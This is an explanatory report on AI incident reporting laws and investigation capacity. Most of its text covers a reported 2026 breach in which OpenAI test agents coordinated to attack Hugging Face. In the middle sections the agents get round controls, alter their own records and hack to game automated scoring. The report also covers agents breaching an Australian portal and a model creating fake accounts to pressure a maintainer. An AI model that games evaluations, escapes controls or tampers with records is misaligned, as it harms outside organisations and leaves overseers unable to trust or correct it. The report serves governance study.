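# Mandatory investigation of AI incidents and the capacity of investigating bodies

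## Serious AI incidents and who must investigate them now

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. Researchers have catalogued such events for years, mostly from news stories. More recently, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to notify a public authority when the harm is serious. These laws leave nearly all the work of finding the cause to the company whose system failed. The United States has long handled aviation differently. After an airliner crashes there, a federal board with its own investigators works out the causes and publishes them. It is an open question whether AI needs something similar for every serious incident, and whether any public body could keep up. The answers depend on what the law counts as an incident and what it already requires afterwards.

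### Reports, investigations and audits

Suppose a town's water company lets an AI system set the chlorine dose in its supply. One night the system raises the dose far above the safe level, and twelve people end up in hospital.

The firm that built the system sends the authorities an incident report, which gives the date, the product and the fact that twelve people fell ill. The company involved usually writes such a report, which may fill a single page and can be completely accurate without explaining why the chlorine level rose.

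A safety investigation tries to find out why an incident happened so that it doesn't happen again. Investigators copy the system's logs, try to reproduce the error, and interview the staff who were on duty. They might find that a broken sensor gave the system a false reading, or that the system misread a correct one and the alarm meant to alert staff had been switched off because it rang too often. They then report the causes and recommend changes, without assigning blame or liability.

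An enforcement investigation covers the same incident as a safety investigation, but its investigators determine whether anyone broke the law, and it can end in penalties. It draws on the same logs and witnesses, but the witnesses now have a reason to call a lawyer before they talk. Some countries therefore keep the two kinds of inquiry apart and give safety investigators a *safe space*, meaning legal protection that keeps what people tell them from being disclosed or used against the speaker.

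An auditor compares a company's systems and controls with a standard, usually on a schedule, whether or not an incident has occurred. An auditor visiting the water company in April might have noted the silent alarm. But an audit covers only what the standard lists, so the auditor might also have found nothing wrong if the fault lay outside it.

An investigation is *independent* if the organisation under investigation does not control its scope, its access to evidence or its publication. An outside expert fails this test, however honest, if the water company hires and briefs them and can forbid them to publish. An investigation is *mandatory* if a body must open it once set criteria are met. A body with this duty falls short if its *coverage*, the share of qualifying incidents it investigates, is below 100%, or if it has a *backlog* of investigations that it has not finished within its time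 limit.

In another version of the same story, an engineer happens to look at the screen at two in the morning, sees the dose climbing and closes the valve before anyone drinks the water. The fault is identical and the lesson is just as useful, but this is a near miss, and whether anyone outside the company hears of it depends on how the law defines an incident.

### What counts as an incident

The most widely borrowed definition of an "AI incident" comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. It covers an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities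 or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this wording with that of the newer laws and the public databases. The poisoned town meets the OECD definition. Nobody came to harm on the night of the closed valve, so it falls under a separate OECD term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The definition does not bind companies, but governments and databases use it as a common vocabulary.

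The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches legal duties to a narrower term, "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An incident that put twelve people in hospital would probably meet this definition. As Sidhu and colleagues note, the definition requires actual harm, so it again excludes near misses.

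California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only frontier developers, which the statute defines as companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It uses the term "critical safety incident", and there are four ways to have one:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
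- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

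Only the last of these covers an event before anyone is harmed. It is narrow, because the water system would have to run on a frontier model and that model would have to have deceived its developer. An ordinary wrong dose, caught in time, is not reportable in California. It is doubtful that even the version with twelve patients is reportable. Twelve is well short of fifty, so someone would have to argue that the overdose amounted to losing control of the model.

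New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's term and definition. An earlier version set much higher thresholds for safety incidents, requiring at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or a billion dollars in damage. The final text therefore covers more events than that version would have, but like California's law, it does not cover near misses.

Some voluntary databases accept a wider range of cases. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue to which anyone can submit a case, accepts an alleged harm "or near harm event", so it could include the closed valve if someone reported it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries formally collect near misses to help detect danger, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

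The definitions also don't specify when a single incident begins and ends, or how to count harm that one model spreads thinly over many people and many deployments. If the same dosing software runs in forty towns and makes the same mistake in nine of them, that could be one incident or nine. A duty to investigate every serious incident could therefore mean very different amounts of work, depending on a counting rule that nobody has yet written.

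### The European Union

The AI Act has two reporting tracks, one for high-risk systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models.

High-risk systems are those that serve as safety components in regulated products or are used in listed sensitive areas such as education, the administration of justice or the water supply. Under Article 73, the firm that puts such a system on the market (the provider) must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces product rules in the country where the incident happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within a fixed number of days of becoming aware of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

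General-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and AI agents, come under separate articles of the Act. A provider whose model poses what the Act calls systemic risk must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for these models. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 does. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Code as voluntary guidance on how providers can meet their obligations. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must still report serious incidents under the Act, but isn't committed to the Code's deadlines.

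| Event | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights or a model copying itself out | no separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

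Once a provider has reported a serious incident, Article 73 requires it to investigate the causes without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must cooperate with the authorities and tell them before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later evaluation of the causes. This last rule is sensible because it preserves evidence for anyone else who might want to investigate.

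The authority can demand documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. Within seven days of the notification it must take appropriate measures, which for a product that presents a serious risk can mean withdrawal or recall. If it has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, Article 79 obliges it to evaluate the system. Of the laws discussed here, this comes closest to requiring an outside investigation, but the evaluation assesses whether the dosing system met the Act's requirements. A system could meet all of them and still poison a town, and the evaluation would not have to explain how that happened.

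The Code follows the same pattern. Signatories must describe the chain of events and supply a root-cause analysis, meaning an account of the underlying failures that produced the incident. They must also report related patterns from their own monitoring, which can include near misses. They must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission can request information and evaluate a model itself, with outside experts if it wishes, but it is not obliged to do either after an incident.

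Much of this does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU's member states finally approved on 29 June 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed sensitive uses, including the water company's, and the later one to safety components of regulated products. Because Article 73 binds the providers of high-risk systems, its deadlines will probably have little effect before then. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

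Gardhouse and colleagues raise two problems that the delay will not fix. First, most AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so Article 73 may not cover an agent that does damage. Second, supervising agents takes deep technical expertise that governments currently struggle to pay for, and an authority with the right to read source code needs staff who can understand it.

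### California and New York

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

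The report can be short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened, and must indicate whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The Office must review reports from developers and may review those from members of the public. SB 53 requires neither the Office nor the developer to establish causes, which makes it weaker on this point than Article 73. The state's public records law does not cover the reports, but the public will get an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, starting in 2027. If a large developer fails to report, the Attorney General can sue it for up to a million dollars per violation, but the suit would concern the missing report rather than the incident.

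In July 2026, in one of the year's best-known AI incidents, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Officials in California, OpenAI's home state, said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. That conclusion is easy to reach under the statute because nobody was hurt, which rules out most of the definition, and the deception clause applies only where catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

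New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul's office, announcing the agreement on the law in December 2025, said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and that a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee them. The deadline is shorter than California's fifteen days, but the 72 hours still begin only when the developer realises that it has something to report.

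Companies can be late to discover an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the delay between the tip and its detection.

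### The federal government

No federal statute requires US developers to report that their AI systems have misbehaved, except in a few sectors such as road vehicles, but the White House has been demanding such reports since October 2026.

The Philadelphia tip was part of a larger disclosure. Anthropic also told the government that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a form had found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. None went any further. The disclosure came within days of 4 October, when President Trump announced a White House task force on AI called the "Super Intelligence Force". (Trump has directed the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general.) In a statement carried by RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*,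 the task force responded that notifying the government and repairing the harm "is not optional", and called it a critical national security duty. The task force named no penalties and, as UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* observed, did not explain how anyone would check compliance.

The demand is best read as an announcement that rules may follow. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation, around the start of February 2027. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is responsible for designing the reporting process. At the task force's meeting on 12 November, he spoke of progress on national standards but not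 of a finished system, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

In October the task force had warned of unspecified consequences for companies that kept quiet, but at the November meeting officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months so that AI companies would come forward, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. As with the safe space, the reasoning is that a company that expects punishment for a candid report will write a less candid one. But a year's restraint by agencies is much weaker than a protection written into statute, so it would reassure a careful general counsel less.

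The most detailed federal text is voluntary. On 16 October the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, published ten practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their two central definitions. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

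The guidance's definition does not depend on harm to outsiders. If the chlorine system were an agent that had overridden its dosing limit without instruction, the night of the closed valve could count as a full control incident, although nobody fell ill. It would not count if a saboteur had planted text that tricked the agent into raising the dose, because the guidance treats an action directed by an adversary as instructed. Nor would it count if the agent had misread a sensor but stayed within the operator's limits, even if twelve people were in hospital. The guidance therefore covers near misses that the statutes do not, and excludes some accidents that the EU's definition would cover.

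The practices also come closer than any of the statutes to describing an investigation. They call for preserving evidence, keeping tamper-proof logs, reconstructing what the agents did, analysing root causes and writing an after-action report. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should preserve the model's weights and its test environment as far as an investigation needs them. Developers should also share what they learn about incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and with the public where appropriate. They would do all of this work themselves, and they may decline to do any of it.

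Two bills in Congress would put a reporting duty into law.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The bill would require companies to notify the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents. In the gravest cases, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), these incidents include models trying to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, so companies would have to report some near misses. Moran kept the bill narrow, hoping it would move faster than broader ones.

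The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is one of the broader bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. It combines incident reporting with risk-management frameworks and independent audits, in tiers that depend on the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. They would have to report unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model even if no one was injured, whereas California's law excludes most near misses because it requires an injury. As introduced, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it gives the officials who receive the reports no subpoena power and no right to demand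 documents. Those officials would learn the date of the incident, why it qualified and whether it involved internal use. For anything more, they would depend on future regulations and the developer's goodwill.

Section 9(b) of the bill as introduced would also bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). This would include the reporting rules in SB 53 and RAISE. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws and make more incidents reportable. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes as of 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

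Neither bill has become law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had cleared eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. The next Congress will be friendlier because Democrats take over both houses that month, though AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hold the industry back.

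### Who has to find out why

According to GovAI's brief, the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation of an incident. SB 53, the federal practices and the FRONTIER Act as introduced do not require one either. Some outside investigation followed the Hugging Face breach, but it was voluntary and limited in scope, and GovAI judged that it left important questions unanswered.

Of the arrangements now taking shape in Washington, the nearest to completion is the White House accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed in late September 2026. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes its "four layers of controls and audits", which include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model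 safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such audits may well prevent some incidents, but the accord is voluntary, the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor does not have to explain anything to the public after an incident. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims itself. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* he suggests that auditors report to corporate boards while officials keep the power to check compliance and pursue enforcement.

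The Department of Justice announced a task force on 5 November to organise its criminal and civil cases involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* sets out its remit. Prosecutors can compel evidence more forcefully than any other body discussed here, but they choose their cases and look for unlawful conduct. If the chlorine overdose came from a design flaw that broke no law, they would have no reason to keep investigating until someone understood it.

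A new cross-party group in the House, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose chairs include Moran, plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction and to assess what went wrong. As a caucus, it has no investigators and cannot compel anyone to talk to it. It will rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, according to Lau and colleagues.

Neither the AI Act nor the two state laws requires anyone outside the company to find out why a model behaved as it did after an incident. The Commission can then examine a frontier developer's model, and American prosecutors can compel evidence if they suspect a crime. GovAI recommends independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and a bill from Senator Ed Markey would create a federal board to carry out such investigations.

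## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and its outside investigation

Although no law required it to, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine part of the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The researchers later published their findings and the terms of the examination, which they had agreed on with OpenAI.

The breach grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill for which OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face lasting several days, getting round OpenAI's controls and sometimes altering their own records. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how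 the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates how capable and dangerous advanced AI systems are. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and he worked for METR as a contractor. The three agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, taking no fee, and started investigating that evening. One of them recalled in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this was a week before OpenAI gave a talk on the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. Their findings came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's post-mortem. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical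 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37.

### Seven questions

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them only for testing;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- what reasoning they gave, and how it changed;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
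- whether they worked together, and how;
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour.

The first six questions resemble those in a general framework that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which produced one of the few findings about causes. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs in ExploitGym can't be broken into in the way the instructions demand, so agents assigned to them had a strong reason to look for a way to cheat. Because OpenAI had launched so many agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days, those looking for a way to cheat could pool their efforts.

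OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model had first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These dates excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using during training since May, and the agents' continued break-ins to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

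Regardless of date, OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security damage, and the company's own inquiry and planned repairs were off limits to the investigators. They also could not ask how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

These limits greatly reduced what anyone could learn about causes. In early July the agents caused an outage in an internal OpenAI system. The company opened a security investigation on 5 July, paused some evaluations, and approved a restart on 7 July. Four days later its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. An accident investigator would want to know who approved the restart, what they knew about the outage and whether anyone objected. Wijk and colleagues give the dates, but the agreement kept them from judging how OpenAI had handled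 the problem.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Most of the evidence came from transcripts, which are logs of an agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators eventually obtained about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to work out what they were missing and ask for it.

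The investigators never had access to the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the breach, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is understandable as a security measure, but it meant that the investigators could not rerun the incident on that model with one detail changed, for instance with every task solvable, to see whether the agents would still have attacked.

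The investigators also had more transcripts than they could read in their six days on site. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if every transcript were only a million tokens long, three people reading full-time would need more than ten years to read them all.

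They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 worth of API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), which the company supplied free. Wijk and colleagues call these agents "often-unreliable". For example, one left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

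The analysis agents also tended to take the attackers' point of view. One summarised a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, since the attacker had the approval of the other agents on the message board.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help with their analysis, which was particularly awkward because about 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. They did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have. They spot-checked what they could of more than a thousand pages of output, much of it hard to follow. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they could not have done a comparable investigation in the time they had without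 AI. A permanent investigating body would probably want to use a model from a different developer. It would then need either permission to show one company's secrets to another company's system, or an open model it could run on its own machines.

### From two days to six

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the final day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the evidence was and had hardly had time to look at the newest part.

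On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option, saying the full set would take substantial time to assemble. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August so they could ask how the existing data had been assembled.

On this second visit they began matching messages on the board to the agents that had written them, which let them measure how much was missing from their transcripts. Of 100 messages drawn at random, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could match only three of those to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Both drafts so far had been based on that 30%.

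OpenAI then invited the investigators back a third time, for 15 and 16 August, and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected with a simple search, some of which they already had. The investigators repeated their check with another 100 messages and identified the likely author of 99. Allowing for gaps within individual transcripts, they estimated they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

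The larger set of transcripts let the investigators correct their account as well as add to it. They learned that agents had altered parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in what looked like small tests, and they could now work out the order of the agents' projects. They also found that a name they had taken for a phase of one project belonged to an agent that had organised much of the cheating. A report published after the first visit could have been honest about its gaps and still have missed this agent's central role.

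OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily offering the extra days, but the investigators could not have insisted on them. If the company had not invited them back, the account based on 30% of the activity would have been final.

### How independent was it?

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms of their work. It used this right mostly to protect what it regarded as intellectual property. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

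Beyond redactions, OpenAI's feedback over several rounds of drafts led the investigators to make corrections and change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions. The footnote is admirably frank, but it gives critics much of the evidence they need to question the investigation's independence.

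Several of those critics commented on the LessWrong forum's version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit the text and METR's access to the next incident would depend on the company's goodwill. The commenter praised the investigators, blamed OpenAI for the terms, and wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after a plane crash, with the law requiring it if necessary.

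Another commenter thought the team was far too small and objected to using GPT-5.6 Sol to examine similar models. The commenter wrote that using it this way may be tolerable now but would fail catastrophically if the models were really scheming together.

A third complained that the agents were already coordinating when the agreed window opened, so the records that might explain how they started lay outside it. The investigators had seen only one transcript from before 6 July, which OpenAI provided at their request. On this view, the investigators should have demanded the earlier material, and withdrawn or protested publicly if OpenAI refused. The objection is serious, because the start of the coordination is an obvious place to look for a cause. But if the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's version.

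The LessWrong moderator who chose the report for special promotion called it much better than a first-party report alone, but hoped for more thorough investigations in future. The investigators consider the investigation an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought them in during its own inquiry, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and raised their data-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also let them publish the terms of the arrangement, which is how critics learned of the terms they object to.

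The critics are right that the investigation was not independent, since OpenAI had considerable control over its scope, access to evidence and publication. It is still a valuable precedent for how much evidence a company can give outsiders within three weeks, and another developer will find it harder to argue that sharing raw transcripts is impossible.

### The Senate and California

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI two weeks after the two reports appeared. In a letter of 9 September, he accused the company of having "redacted many important details" and of recklessness in continuing to test its models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. He gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026),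 which reported the letter, described the METR and Redwood investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. Hawley also wanted records of OpenAI's policies and its handling of rogue AI activity, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter the same day with a deadline of 24 September, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

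Hawley was asking about the decisions that METR's agreement had excluded. A senator's letter is only a request, but Senate committees can subpoena documents and sworn testimony, and a private confidentiality agreement is generally no defence against a subpoena. In principle, senators could therefore obtain the passages that OpenAI redacted and question the investigators about what they saw. METR's president, Chris Painter, has already given the Senate written testimony on the breach and on similar problems across the industry. METR dates the testimony 30 September in its list of publications.

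A subcommittee's staff probably could not analyse 1,300 transcripts even if they obtained them. An election could also affect the inquiry, because the chair of a Senate subcommittee comes from the majority party.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further than the senators, even though the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is the company's own and is not a count of confirmed attacks on other organisations. Still, by mid-November the state had at least the beginning of an answer to whether the breach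 was part of a wider pattern, a question METR could not ask.

Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The suit makes claims under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

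If the case goes ahead, California's lawyers can demand internal emails and question managers under oath. They can ask about safeguards, the July restart and events after 13 July if these are relevant to their claims. Outside researchers working by invitation have no comparable powers. But the lawyers have to prove only violations, not why the agents behaved as they did. Evidence may stay under seal, and a settlement could end the case before any of it becomes public.

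The outside investigation is useful to both sides. In his complaint, Bonta puts the number of attacking agents at about 700, the same figure that METR and Redwood had published. OpenAI, in its statement to the Associated Press, cited the publication of independent reports as a sign of its transparency. The next company to have a similar incident will probably ask its lawyers whether the credit for inviting investigators is worth the risk of giving a prosecutor a detailed timeline.

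### Incidents in Australia, at Anthropic and at the UK's AI Security Institute

A week before the window that OpenAI set for METR, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government statistics portal while researching medical spending. The break-in occurred on 19 June, Australian time. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

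According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, three days before METR and Redwood's final visit. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and it remained unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

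Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He now thinks it should have given notice with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is a basic problem for any duty to investigate, because the investigating body may depend on the company to learn of an incident.

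Australia has since set up a forensic investigation of the breach and a separate taskforce to review how the government responds to such incidents. It is also considering mandatory reporting. OpenAI is still searching its own records for other cases, which it says costs more than $500,000 a day for about 7,000 dedicated processors and 50 petabytes of data. METR and Redwood used less than that daily cost in API credits during their entire investigation. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

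The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, investigated an incident in one of its own tests. In July 2026 it was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the sort of experiment that METR and Redwood could not run on OpenAI's main model. Institute staff replayed the scenario with details changed, and found that telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The institute had the technical skill and access to investigate the model properly, but because it had also set up the test, it could not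 judge the precautions independently.

Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* covers four separate cases in the company's own testing programme. In each, Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July. It found the fourth in August, before METR's outside investigation was properly under way, when staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a batch that their first search had missed. Anthropic then widened that search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no further cases of similar severity.

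Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It searched its training data and methods for the origin of this habit but found no definitive root cause, so an outside body with less access should not expect to find one every time.

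The agreement Anthropic signed with METR in September 2026 is much broader than OpenAI's. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The work was initially to last eight weeks, with extensions by mutual agreement, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

On 5 November, after 11 weeks of work, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report was separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents. As of 23 November, METR had listed no findings from that inquiry.

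## Automated vehicle crashes in the United States

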